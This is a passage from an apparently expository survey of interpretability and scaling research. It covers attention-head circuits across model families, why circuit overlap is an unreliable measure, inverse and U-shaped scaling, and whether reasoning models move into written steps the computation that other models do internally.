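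In Qwen2.5-3B, two heads in layer 24 seem to produce the answer. The two main directions of variation in the model's vectors separate the "yes" questions from the "no" questions only after that layer. Pushing either head's output along the separating direction shifted the model's answer and often reversed it. The three other Qwen models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, also had one or two such heads at a middle or late layer.

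Bhardia and colleagues patched each head's value from a question with the answer "yes" into one with the answer "no", and measured how much of the difference in logits this restored. In Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the questions were already separated before the layer with the most influential head, so that head seems to pass on an answer that earlier parts have worked out. The researchers conclude that these models spread the comparison over many parts.

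| Model | Restored by the strongest head | Restored by the second strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 32% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 37% | 20% |
| Qwen3-4B | 33% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22% | 13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23% | 9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8% | 7% |

By this measure, only Gemma stands out. Llama's strongest head matters about as much as Qwen2.5-7B's, and its lead over the second-strongest head is larger. The case for a different mechanism in Llama therefore depends mainly on when the answers separate, and examining only two directions of variation can miss a separation along a third. Llama and Gemma are also the two largest models in the study and the only ones listed as instruction-tuned, so size or instruction tuning could explain the difference instead of model family.

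The design of the attention layers is another candidate. In standard attention, which Pythia uses, every head has its own weights that determine which tokens it attends to and what it copies from them. In grouped-query attention, which Qwen2.5 uses to save memory, several heads share some of these weights. Venkatesh removed attention heads one at a time, starting with the most important, and counted how many removals it took to cause 80% of the possible damage on three tasks.

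| Task | Pythia (160M, 1.4B, 6.9B) | Qwen2.5 (0.5B, 1.5B, 7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Repeated random sequences | Over 20, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
| Facts that all three models know | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 |

Model family predicts these numbers much better than model size does. But part of the contrast may arise simply because removing one shared set of weights in Qwen2.5-7B affects seven heads at once. The two families also differ in their training data and methods, as Venkatesh acknowledges, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of attention design.

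In the Qwen2.5 models, factual recall seems to change abruptly with size. Removing all the attention heads in the first layer (layer 0) cut accuracy by 36% in the 0.5-billion-parameter model, 97% in the 1.5-billion model and 93% in the 7-billion model. The most important head for recall was in layer 4 in the smallest model but in layer 0 in the two larger ones. The most important head for the indirect object task also moved to layer 0 in the larger models. Venkatesh gives two different figures for the number of removals needed to break recall in the smallest model, one in one place and eight in another.

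Venkatesh calls this a phase transition, but it might not be a change in how the models recall facts. If two unrelated tasks both fail without the first layer, that layer may do some general processing that every task needs. Removing heads elsewhere did little harm, which rules out general fragility but not this possibility. Testing whether the larger models can still predict ordinary text without the first-layer heads would help show whether the change is specific to recall.

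None of these numbers determines which algorithm the circuit uses. One attention head could carry out the same steps as fifty, so a developer who changes the attention design between two generations of a model might change the circuit's structure without changing its algorithm.

### Features shared between languages

Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests that size has a different effect. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, many of the same features were central to the computation in all three languages. Features specific to one language mattered mostly near the input and output.

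They then gave Haiku and a smaller model the same paragraphs in several languages and recorded which features became active. In both models, translations of the same paragraph shared the most features in the middle layers. They shared more features in Haiku than in the smaller model, especially when the languages used different writing systems, such as English and Chinese.

A model could develop a shared mechanism for several languages by replacing each language's narrow mechanism with a general one. It could also gradually extend one language's mechanism to accept input from the others, much as better models seem to reuse digit circuits for numbers written in words. The comparison can't distinguish these possibilities, because it counts active features in two finished models and doesn't trace how either developed. The features also come from a separate imitation network for each model, and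 a difference between those networks could explain some of the result.

### Why circuit overlap is unreliable

Many comparisons of circuits depend on overlap, the share of two circuits' combined connections that appear in both. Neither high nor low overlap reliably shows whether the circuits use the same mechanism.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* studies circuits extracted from the same network on the same task. Five Pythia models read a list of random words, followed by a repeat of its beginning, and had to predict the word that came next in the original list. The team extracted circuits separately for words of different frequencies, from rare to very common, three times for each frequency.

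In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for words of different frequencies overlapped by 37% on average, close to the 39% overlap between circuits from repeated extractions at the same frequency. The low overlap therefore does not show that the model copies rare and common words differently. The circuits also worked almost equally well on one another's examples. Across the five models, a circuit's accuracy on examples from another extraction at the same frequency was 99% to 102% of its accuracy on its own examples. Connections found for only one frequency helped with words of other frequencies 81% to 97% as much as with words of their own frequency.

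Extracting the circuit twice from one checkpoint of this model can give an overlap of only 39%, so the same overlap between two checkpoints would not show that the mechanism had changed. The figure also can't be compared between model sizes, because repeated extractions from Pythia-70M overlapped by 80%, about twice as much.

The tests can detect a real difference. The team trained small transformers on two rules, copying a word from the prompt after one cue and recalling a memorized answer after another. In six of them, ablations confirmed that the two rules used different parts of the model. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79%, and circuits for different rules by 21%. More tellingly, connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

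A model can have two circuits for the same task that share few connections. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for a circuit that solves the indirect object task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections. The first circuit had 1,158 connections and the second had 1,289, but they shared only 96, an overlap of 4.1%. Each circuit ranked the correct name higher every time, even with everything outside it set to zero.

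Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has many mechanisms for the task, each sufficient by itself. But when they removed the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing between the two names would give, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's connections were still in place. Either the 96 connections the two circuits share matter a great deal, or the rest of the network interferes with the second circuit when the first is missing. The search may therefore have found sets of connections that can solve the task in isolation but don't correspond to separate methods in normal use. In either case, finding a faithful circuit at one checkpoint and a very different one at the next wouldn't show that the model had changed its method.

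The opposite mistake is also possible, because one circuit can contain two mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box and extracted a single circuit from Llama-3.1-8B. On a scale where 1 matches the full model, its faithfulness was 0.92 on the additions and 0.70 on the boxes. Circuits extracted from each task alone nearly always failed on the other, with scores of −0.17 and 0.12. A researcher could not have told from the mixed circuit's high scores that it combined two mechanisms. If a model used two methods for one task and gradually shifted from one to the other, the circuit extracted at each checkpoint could contain both and hide the shift.

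Such mixtures may be common even within a single task. The same researchers wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing details such as sentence structure or the number of people mentioned, and tested whether the circuit for one variant worked on another. Of 136 comparisons in three models, each circuit worked on the other's variant in 43, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for finding the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on questions about the first object and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

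The overlap between two circuits hardly predicted whether each worked on the other variant. Median overlap was 54% when both did, 55% when only one did and 45% when neither did. Rai and colleagues point out that when only one circuit works on the other variant, one mechanism could contain the other or the two could share some parts. Containment would fit an extension, but shared parts could also occur halfway through a replacement.

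These results weaken some of the evidence for continuity more than the rest. The findings about the indirect object task in Pythia hold up fairly well, because Tigges and colleagues tested what each group of heads does rather than relying on finding the same connections. Their findings for the other three tasks are less secure. For example, they found that larger models had more stable circuits during training, but they measured stability by how much a circuit's heads and MLPs overlapped between checkpoints. They did not estimate how much that overlap would vary if they extracted the circuit repeatedly from one checkpoint.

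A better test for a single network in training would be to ablate everything in the later checkpoint except the circuit found in the earlier one, then see whether the model still answers correctly. If it fails, other heads may just have taken over the same steps, so researchers would also have to check what the new heads do. Between models of different sizes, researchers can compare only the roles that components play.

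### How far the evidence reaches

Tigges and colleagues traced circuits in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, and the largest model in the other comparisons of open models has 9 billion. Anthropic has not disclosed the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku, its small model in 2024. The open model DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters, about 240 times as many as the largest of those Pythia models, although it uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token.

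Small models also already do these tasks well, so a larger model has little to gain from a new method. And Pythia's training was short by current standards. The sudden reversals that Wen and colleagues found in OLMo3 came after more than 2 trillion tokens, about seven times the length of Pythia's entire training. An algorithm that stays the same for 300 billion tokens might be replaced in a run of that length.

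## What U-shaped and inverse scaling reveal about changes of strategy

Researchers have mostly traced circuits in small models, but they can measure accuracy even in the largest ones. Accuracy usually rises with size, but on some tasks it falls as models grow and then recovers. Different processes can produce this U-shaped curve, so the curve alone can't establish that larger models replaced a bad method that medium-sized models had learned. In the case that researchers have traced most closely, adding a new computation was enough to reverse the model's errors.

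### The Inverse Scaling Prize

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse. Of the 99 submissions, 11 won third prizes. The organizers gave no higher prizes because no task showed clearly enough that the failure would matter in practice. They tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind whose training computation ranged over five orders of magnitude, and kept some private so that contestants couldn't tailor tasks to those models' quirks. People hired to check the answers agreed with at least 98% of them on every task.

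One winner, NeQA, consists of 300 common-sense questions with the word "not" inserted. One question is "A beagle is not a type of _____?", with "dog" as answer A and "pigeon" as answer B, which is correct. The model's answer is the letter to which it gives the higher probability. The smallest models choose almost at random. Many larger ones do worse than random, apparently because they connect beagles with dogs but miss the "not".

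McKenzie and colleagues sorted the winning tasks by four proposed causes.

| Proposed cause | Tasks | Example of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized text outweighs the instructions | Resisting Correction, Memo Trap, Redefine, Prompt Injection | Ending a famous saying in the usual way when told to end it with another word |
| The model imitates human mistakes | Modus Tollens | Rejecting a valid logical argument that people often get wrong |
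| An easier task resembles the real one | NeQA, Sig Figs, Pattern Match Suppression, Into the Unknown | Rounding to two decimal places when asked for two significant digits |
| The examples in the prompt are correct but misleading | Hindsight Neglect, Repetitive Algebra | Calling a bad bet a good decision because it happened to win |

These causes are hypotheses based on the models' answers, since nobody in the contest examined the models' internals. Small models' high scores also don't always come from a good method. In Pattern Match Suppression, the model has to break the pattern in a sequence such as A, B, A, B, A by ending it with another A. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that small models do better at this because they are worse at picking up the pattern. In Modus Tollens, the right answer is always "Yes", and most models scored either near 100% or near 0%. A small model that answers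 "Yes" to everything would get a perfect score without using logic, so the drop in scores at larger sizes could come from a change in that default answer.

### Curves that turn upward

Models in the contest had up to 280 billion parameters. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested four sizes of Google's PaLM on the same tasks. The largest had 540 billion parameters and was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. As model size increased, accuracy fell and then rose on six of the eleven tasks. Performance kept getting worse on four others (Redefine, Pattern Match Suppression, Into the Unknown and Prompt Injection), and accuracy rose throughout on Repetitive Algebra.

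Several of the recoveries are slight. McKenzie and colleagues note that on NeQA, Memo Trap and Resisting Correction, large PaLM models still did worse than small ones. The recovery was much stronger on Sig Figs and Hindsight Neglect. The Hindsight Neglect prompt contains ten examples in which good bets win and bad bets lose, followed by a bad bet that wins. Accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, then jumped to 100% in GPT-4. But on Memo Trap, GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model, so recovery on one task doesn't imply recovery on others.

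Changing the prompt also changed the curves. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example, the curves for three of the four tasks on which accuracy had kept falling with model size became U-shaped, and the curve for the fourth, Redefine, became flat. When the example also included written reasoning, accuracy rose steadily with size on NeQA, Into the Unknown and Pattern Match Suppression, and was nearly perfect at every size on Modus Tollens. It also rose steadily on Redefine, but mainly because the smaller models did worse than they had with the plain example.

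An example in the prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so the largest PaLM must already have had a better way to do these tasks than the one the original prompt triggered. A falling curve can show the method a prompt triggers, even when the model has a better one.

### Three causes of the same curve

Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier "distractor task". On this account, small models can do neither task, so they guess, medium-sized models do the distractor task, and large models ignore it and do the real one. They did not test this explanation, and it doesn't settle whether a large model still runs the mechanism that does the distractor task.

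In NeQA, a medium-sized model may use a shortcut that picks the answer most closely associated with beagles. A large model could replace this shortcut with a mechanism that handles the negated question as a whole. It could also extend the shortcut, so that it still connects beagles with dogs but a later step detects the "not" and reverses the choice. An extension is plausible because, as McKenzie and colleagues note, a distractor can be a necessary step in the real task. Replacement and extension would both produce the same curve.

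A U-shaped curve can also arise from averaging different kinds of questions. Suppose half the questions on a test have a tempting wrong answer, and the other half require knowledge that only large models have:

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a tempting wrong answer | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Questions that require more knowledge | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Whole test | 55% | 40% | 60% |

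As models grow, the overall score falls and then recovers, but accuracy never recovers on the questions where it fell. The large model may use the same shortcut on those questions as the medium one.

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found that real tests do combine questions whose scores follow different curves. They tested 56 models on the 14,042 questions in MMLU, a test of academic and general knowledge, and divided the questions into ten groups by difficulty. As training computation increased, scores on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while scores on the easiest rose, fell and rose again. At first these changes roughly canceled out, so the overall score stayed flat until both groups began to improve.

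Wu and Lo's grouping of the questions probably exaggerates this pattern. They measured difficulty by how well the less capable of the 56 models did on each question. The weakest of these models mostly guess, so they score about the same on every question. If somewhat better models score lower than that on a question, their scores pull the average down and the question is sorted into the hard group. If they score higher, it is sorted into the easy group. A fairer test would group questions by their content before looking at any scores.

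Their example of a hard question is also less clear than it seems. It asks which way heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. On average, weaker models gave 18% probability to the right answer, "cold to hot without external energy", and 29% to "hot to cold without external energy". Wu and Lo infer that the models overlooked "doesn't". But the models also gave 29% to "cold to hot ever", a wrong answer they could choose without overlooking the word.

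To help tell whether a shortcut was replaced or corrected, researchers could look for parts that the large model uses and the medium one lacks, then disable them. If the shortcut is still active, its wrong answers should return and accuracy should fall below chance. If the shortcut is gone, the model should do no worse than guessing. Backup heads could hide either result, so researchers would also have to check what the shortcut's parts add to the logits.

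### A wrong preference early in training

The most thorough study of such a curve, Dahiya and Blondin's *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), follows models through training instead of comparing models of different sizes. They used the indirect object task, in which a sentence names Mary once and John twice and should end with "Mary". They counted an answer as right if "Mary" had a higher logit than "John", which makes chance accuracy 50%. Earlier work had found that the steps behind this ability stay stable in Pythia models once all the parts are in place. Dahiya and Blondin studied the period before that.

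Accuracy in Pythia-160M starts near 50%, drops to 31.7% at step 2,000 and then rises to almost 100%. The right name's logit is on average 0.75 below the repeated name's at the low point and 3.79 above it by the end of training. The model's general ability to predict text improves throughout the dip. Nine other training runs of the same model, with different random starts or data orders, dip to an average of 27.7%.

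The early preference is weak. At the low point, the model assigns a probability of 2.4% to the repeated name and 1.2% to the correct name, and on nearly 99% of prompts its top prediction is neither name.

To find the cause, Dahiya and Blondin looked for attention heads that worsened the answer at the low point, and found 21 in Pythia-160M. On new prompts, they replaced these heads' outputs at the last token with the heads' average outputs from prompts in which no name is repeated. This raised the logit difference between the right and repeated names by 0.80. The same procedure raised it by 0.29 in Pythia-410M and by 0.38 in Pythia-1B. In a separate test on Pythia-160M, replacing the outputs of the chosen set raised the difference by 1.09, while replacing those of 200 other sets of similar heads never raised it by more than 0.06.

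In another intervention, Dahiya and Blondin changed the name that these heads read at the first mention of "John" and left the rest of the prompt as it was. In Pythia-160M, the logit of the original name fell by 2.03 and that of the substituted name rose by 2.26. The heads therefore copy whichever name they read, and a repeated name gives them two places to copy from.

The finished models also have heads that suppress the repeated name. The most important one in Pythia-160M is in layer 8. At step 2,000, this head gives less than 1% of its attention to the second mention of the repeated name and hardly affects that name's logit. At step 3,000, it gives that mention 85% of its attention and lowers the name's logit by 1.34. By the end of training, it lowers the logit by 6.22. Copying thus develops before suppression, and in between, the model gives the wrong name a higher logit than the correct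 one.

Dahiya and Blondin then copied the suppressing head's weights from the end of training into the same head at the low point, leaving the rest of the early model unchanged.

| | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the low point | 31.7% | 29.3% | 36.3% |
| Accuracy after the transplant | 68.7% | 89.3% | 81.0% |
| Logit difference at the low point | −0.75 | −0.70 | −0.54 |
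| Logit difference after the transplant | +0.85 | +1.88 | +0.98 |
| Logit difference at the end of training | +3.79 | +3.09 | +3.23 |
| Share of the gap closed by the transplant | 35.3% | 67.9% | 40.5% |

Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads closed at most 10.7% of the gap.

### Why the recovery involves an added computation

In the transplanted models, the copying heads kept the weights that had made the early models prefer the wrong name. Changing one other head still reversed the average preference, so a model can recover without removing the shortcut.

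The suppressing head's later computation was also new, not just a stronger version of what it did at the low point. When Dahiya and Blondin multiplied the head's output at that point by 16, accuracy in Pythia-160M rose only to 36.3%, because the head had not yet learned where to attend and what to write.

This computation relies on information that earlier hurt the model's performance. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the model's internal values at the second mention of the repeated name with random ones. In Pythia-160M, this raised the logit difference by 0.92 at the low point and lowered it by 4.13 at the end of training. The suppressing head attends to that position, so the information there later helps the model find the name to suppress. This fits an extension of the earlier mechanism better than a replacement.

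However, the final mechanism differs from the old shortcut by more than the added suppression. By the time accuracy recovered, the copying heads did much less harm, and in Pythia-160M the same set of heads eventually became helpful. The transplant therefore shows that adding suppression is enough to reverse the preference, but not that it was the only change behind the natural recovery. Disabling the suppressing head in the fully trained Pythia-160M lowered the logit difference from 3.79 to 1.13 but didn't bring the wrong preference back, and accuracy was still 78%. By then, other heads promote the right name. In Pythia-410M, transplanting eight of these heads along with the suppressing head closed 88.1% of the gap.

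Part of the result extends to other models: disrupting certain information helps early in training and hurts later. Pythia models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters also dip below chance, to 32.3% and 42.0%. In both, replacing the values at the second mention helps at the low point and hurts at the end. In two GPT-2 models from separate training runs, information about the repetition also does harm before the later suppressing head has any effect. OLMo-1B shows a similar reversal, although the early benefit of the intervention is tiny. The role of the starting year also reverses when Pythia models complete a phrase such as "The war lasted from the year 1723 to the year 17". Dahiya and Blondin trace the dip to copying followed by suppression only in the three Pythia models in the table, and they don't know why copying develops first.

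It is uncertain whether the Prize tasks work the same way. PaLM's largest model did not develop from a smaller one, so it had a shortcut to correct only if it learned one during its own training. The syllogism circuit in Pythia is an encouraging parallel, because models with at least 410 million parameters suppress a repeated term, while smaller ones lack a working version of that step. Pattern Match Suppression would be a good task to study next, because the attention heads that continue a repeated pattern are well known. Researchers could check whether those heads still push toward the wrong answer in models that get the task right.

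### Large models that lose to small ones

Recent large models can also do worse than smaller ones on ordinary tests. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) compared 31 models on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. On 115 of them, models with up to 10 billion parameters were more accurate on average than those with at least 70 billion. Hakim then gave these 115 problems to three small and four large models, with and without an instruction to answer briefly, such as in under 50 words for mathematics.

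Without the instruction, the small models got 84.4% right and the large ones 40.2%, a gap of 44.2 percentage points. With it, the large models gained 26.3 points and the small ones lost 3.1, which shrank the gap to 14.8. On the problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, the small models led by 13.1 points without the instruction, but the large ones led by 7.7 with it. The large models also took the lead on science questions from MMLU.

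Hakim concludes that large models have the ability but lose it in long answers. The gain shows that they already had a way to reach many of these answers. But Hakim chose the problems because small models had done well on them and large models badly. Some of those results would have been luck, so almost any change to the prompt should narrow the gap. Testing a neutral rewording would have shown how large this effect was. Selection probably doesn't explain the whole gain, though, because the gap didn't narrow on BoolQ, a reading test where the answer often depends on combining several sentences.

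Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, looked for inverse scaling in models that answer questions about images. They tested 19 models from four families on 29,386 questions and compared larger with smaller models in the same family on each type of question. They counted a comparison as inverse scaling when the smaller model got at least five more questions right than the larger one. This happened in 375 of 10,434 comparisons.

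Many of these cases could be chance. Only 133 of them pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, even before correcting for the number of tests. If larger and smaller models were equally good at everything, luck alone could produce about 520 such results among 10,434 comparisons. The largest differences are much harder to attribute to chance. On puzzles about fitting image pieces together, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL got 84% right, 22 points more than the 32-billion-parameter version. Thirteen types of question also showed inverse scaling in at least three of the four families.

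Accuracy neither rose nor fell steadily with model size in 87% of the affected combinations of model family and question type. Saxena and colleagues compare this to U-shaped scaling, but noise alone will often make a curve with up to eight points go up and down. Models in one family can also differ in training data and in the part that processes images. These curves are therefore weak evidence about whether the models' methods changed.

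A small model can also outscore larger ones because it lacks an ability that misleads them. Cheng, Nguyen and Mastropaolo (2026), in *Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation*, showed models software diagrams with an arrow reversed, so that, for example, "Mammal" inherits from "Elephant". Many models ignored the arrow and answered from what they knew about animals. The 2-billion-parameter version of InternVL3.5 beat all the larger versions on the simplest reversed diagrams, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to its weak vision. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got about 91% right whether or not the arrow was reversed. Treated as a single series, these models' scores would form a U, but the smallest model and GPT-5.4 did well for different reasons.

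### Accuracy that falls with longer reasoning

Accuracy can also fall when the same model writes more before it answers. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave models trivial questions, such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, and added irrelevant statements about probabilities. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly stable.

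Some of the errors look like a known method applied to the wrong problem. One prompt includes the odds that two people in a room share a birthday, and the model has to say how many rooms there are. The answer is one, but models often recognized the birthday paradox and began a complicated calculation. Adding irrelevant statements tended to raise accuracy, especially for o3, probably because the statements made the paradox harder to recognize.

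Longer reasoning isn't always the cause of the errors. In one experiment, Gema and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length. On questions with five irrelevant statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% for the shortest answers to 30% for the longest. But a model may write more because it is already confused, and R1 showed no such decline when the researchers set the amount of reasoning themselves. Claude Opus 4's accuracy declined in both experiments, which is better evidence that longer reasoning causes errors. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) also reports that accuracy rises with the length of reasoning and then falls as the output becomes repetitive, and it cites cases in which a model reaches the right answer and then abandons it. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes that extra reasoning helps when it explores useful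 alternatives and the model has a reliable way to judge them.

As Gema and colleagues raised Claude Opus 4's reasoning budget on logic puzzles, its accuracy improved, then declined, then improved again. They suggest that several strategies compete during long reasoning. Since the weights were the same at every budget, the model was at most using its existing mechanisms differently.

The Prize tasks rarely show this kind of decline. When Gema and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini on nine of them, accuracy mostly stayed level or rose with longer reasoning, and all three models scored above 98% on Modus Tollens. On Memo Trap, however, Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with extended reasoning than without it. The errors that once grew with model size therefore seem mostly different from those that grow with longer reasoning.

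## Whether reasoning models compute in text what other models compute internally

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, sometimes thousands of tokens long, before it answers. Reasoning models do much better than earlier models on mathematics and other tasks with many steps. One explanation, relocation, is that the model writes down partial results that it would otherwise have to hold in its internal vectors. If relocation explained the whole gain, a reasoning model would be no better than earlier models at finding an answer in a single forward pass.

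### The limits of a single forward pass

Within a forward pass, a result from layer 20 can feed only layer 21 and above. A 32-layer model can therefore run dependent steps through at most 32 layers before it produces a token. That token then enters the next pass at the first layer, so over 50 passes a chain of dependent steps can run through 1,600 layers. The token carries little information between passes, though. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, while the vector used to choose it contains thousands of numbers.

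*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what theorists have proved about these limits. The theorems concern transformers that have a fixed number of layers, answer yes or no to inputs of any length $n$, and store each number to about $\log n$ bits. Without written steps, these transformers can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. Those are the problems that can be solved by circuits with a fixed number of layers, a size that grows no faster than some power of $n$, and gates that compute AND, OR, NOT and majority votes.

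| Written tokens for an input of length $n$ | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $n$ | Every problem solvable in linear time, and none that needs much more than quadratic time |
| Up to any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

The last two rows also assume a simplified kind of attention, in which a head averages evenly over the tokens that score highest.

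In the proofs, the transformer uses text as memory while it imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that moves along a tape and reads or writes one symbol at a time. The transformer's vectors can't hold the whole tape, so it logs every move the machine makes and every symbol it writes. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up the logged moves to get that position, finds the machine's last visit there, and reads what the machine wrote.

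A model probably needs written steps to combine a long list of reorderings of five objects. Most theorists think this task lies outside TC⁰, but a model that writes down the current order after each reordering only has to make a simple update each time. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that a number of steps proportional to the input's length is enough for tasks of this kind.

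More steps also continue to help. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, prove that for any reasonable number of steps $r(n)$ that is at least $n$, and any $\varepsilon > 0$,

$$\text{CoT}(r(n)) \subsetneq \text{CoT}(r(n)^{1+\varepsilon})$$

$\text{CoT}(r(n))$ is the set of problems that transformers can solve with at most about $r(n)$ written tokens. A transformer can simulate a Turing machine in about the same number of steps, but the known way to simulate a transformer on a Turing machine takes many more steps. A proof that relies only on these simulations therefore shows only that transformers can solve more problems with $t^9$ steps than with $t$. Le and colleagues closed most of this gap by padding inputs with meaningless symbols, which makes the same number of steps smaller relative to the input's length.

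A transformer allowed $n$ written steps can also answer at once, so some problems are beyond any single pass but solvable with enough written steps. This holds for transformers whose vectors have a fixed length. If the vectors can grow with the input, the answer depends on whether TC⁰ contains every problem solvable in polynomial time, which was still an open question when Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote in August 2026.

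The theorems establish which weights could exist, not which ones training will produce, and they describe inputs of unlimited length. Multiplication is in TC⁰, so the theory does not explain why a model would fail to multiply two short numbers in one pass.

### One multiplication done both ways

When asked for 127 × 82 directly, GPT-5.2 answered 10,314 instead of 10,414. One way to get the right answer is to add 127 × 80 = 10,160 and 127 × 2 = 254.

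| Partial result | If the model answers at once | If the model writes these steps |
|---|---|---|
| Digit products, such as 7 × 8 = 56 | Internal | Internal, unless the model writes them too |
| 127 × 80 = 10,160 | Internal | In the text |
| 127 × 2 = 254 | Internal | In the text |
| 60 + 54 = 114, which carries 1 into the hundreds | Internal, and needed before the first token | Internal, but computed from two numbers in the text |

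A model that groups digits as GPT-5 does would write 10414 as "104" and "14". It has to account for the carry before it writes the first group, because without the carry the hundreds digit is 1 + 2 = 3 and the answer begins with "103". A dropped carry would produce exactly the answer GPT-5.2 gave, but a slightly wrong estimate could produce it too.

When a model writes out its steps, it moves the partial results and the order of the work into the text, but it still does the small calculations internally. It needs some internal mechanism for 7 × 8, just as a child doing column addition needs to know 6 + 9. Writing out the steps can therefore change how a model solves the whole problem without changing its mechanism for the small parts.

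### Accuracy with the written steps removed

The simplest test of whether computation has moved into text is to give one model the same problems with and without written reasoning. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt did this in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), using 907 fairly easy competition problems, mostly from an American contest for middle schools. To prevent reasoning, he told models to give only a number, showed them ten examples of immediate answers and, where the software allowed it, began the reply with "Answer:". Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, got 45.2% of the problems right this way and 90.6% with up to about 12,000 tokens of reasoning.

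Opus 4.5 had the same weights in both conditions, so the written steps account for about half of its correct answers. It could find the rest without them, including the number of ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs, which is 7 × 5 × 3 = 105.

Greenblatt also tested older and competing models without reasoning, on these problems and on generated expressions with five to seven arithmetic operations.

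| Model | Competition problems | Arithmetic expressions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.9% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4 | 16.6% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o | 19.2% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30.2% | 28.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 46.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.1% | 53.2% |

Each company's newer models generally did better than its older ones, so moving computation into text can't fully explain progress in mathematics. Models also got better at computing internally. They may have done so by extending older mechanisms or by learning new ones, and we can't tell which from accuracy alone.

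Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon*, converted such scores into human working time by estimating how long a person takes on problems that a model has an even chance of solving without reasoning. For Opus 4.5 this was about 3.5 minutes, and the figure for leading models had been doubling roughly every nine months. The human times are rough because they are Opus 4.5's own estimates of how long a typical participant in a selective high-school contest would need.

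### Questions that chain facts together

Arithmetic mixes steps that must follow one another with steps that can happen side by side. Questions that chain facts together separate the two better. To name the element whose atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died, a model has to recall 86 before it can look up radon. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, wrote such questions with two, three and four lookups, or hops. He chose facts that models already know and tried to exclude questions that a model could answer by guessing or from memory. These are the accuracies without written reasoning, at each model's best prompt setting:

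| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model was at or near chance on four hops. Progress was also uneven, since Opus 4 did better than the newer Opus 4.5.

In a related test, accuracy fell sharply when questions required one more lookup. Greenblatt asked for sums such as the atomic number of uranium plus Euler's age at death. A model can recall both facts at the same time and then add them, and Opus 4.5 got 85.7% of these questions right. When it had to name the element whose atomic number equaled the sum, it got 7.3% right. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 89.0% to 36.0%. The two sets of questions used slightly different facts, but a drop this large would be expected if the sum becomes available too late in the forward pass for another lookup. With written reasoning, the model could write down the sum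 and then start the lookup from the first layer.

Accuracy depends on more than the number of hops. When Greenblatt put tables of the necessary facts in the prompt and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 answered every two- and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. Following a chain through text in the prompt therefore seems easier than recalling each link from the weights.

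Whether a model can combine two facts internally also depends on where it learned them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni et al., 2024) trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, so that the models could not have already seen the combined answers. The models failed to combine two invented facts internally but could combine an invented fact with a real one. Failure on the invented pairs therefore doesn't show that a model has no internal mechanism for combining facts. The new facts may just be stored where that mechanism can't use them in time.

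### Extra tokens without reasoning

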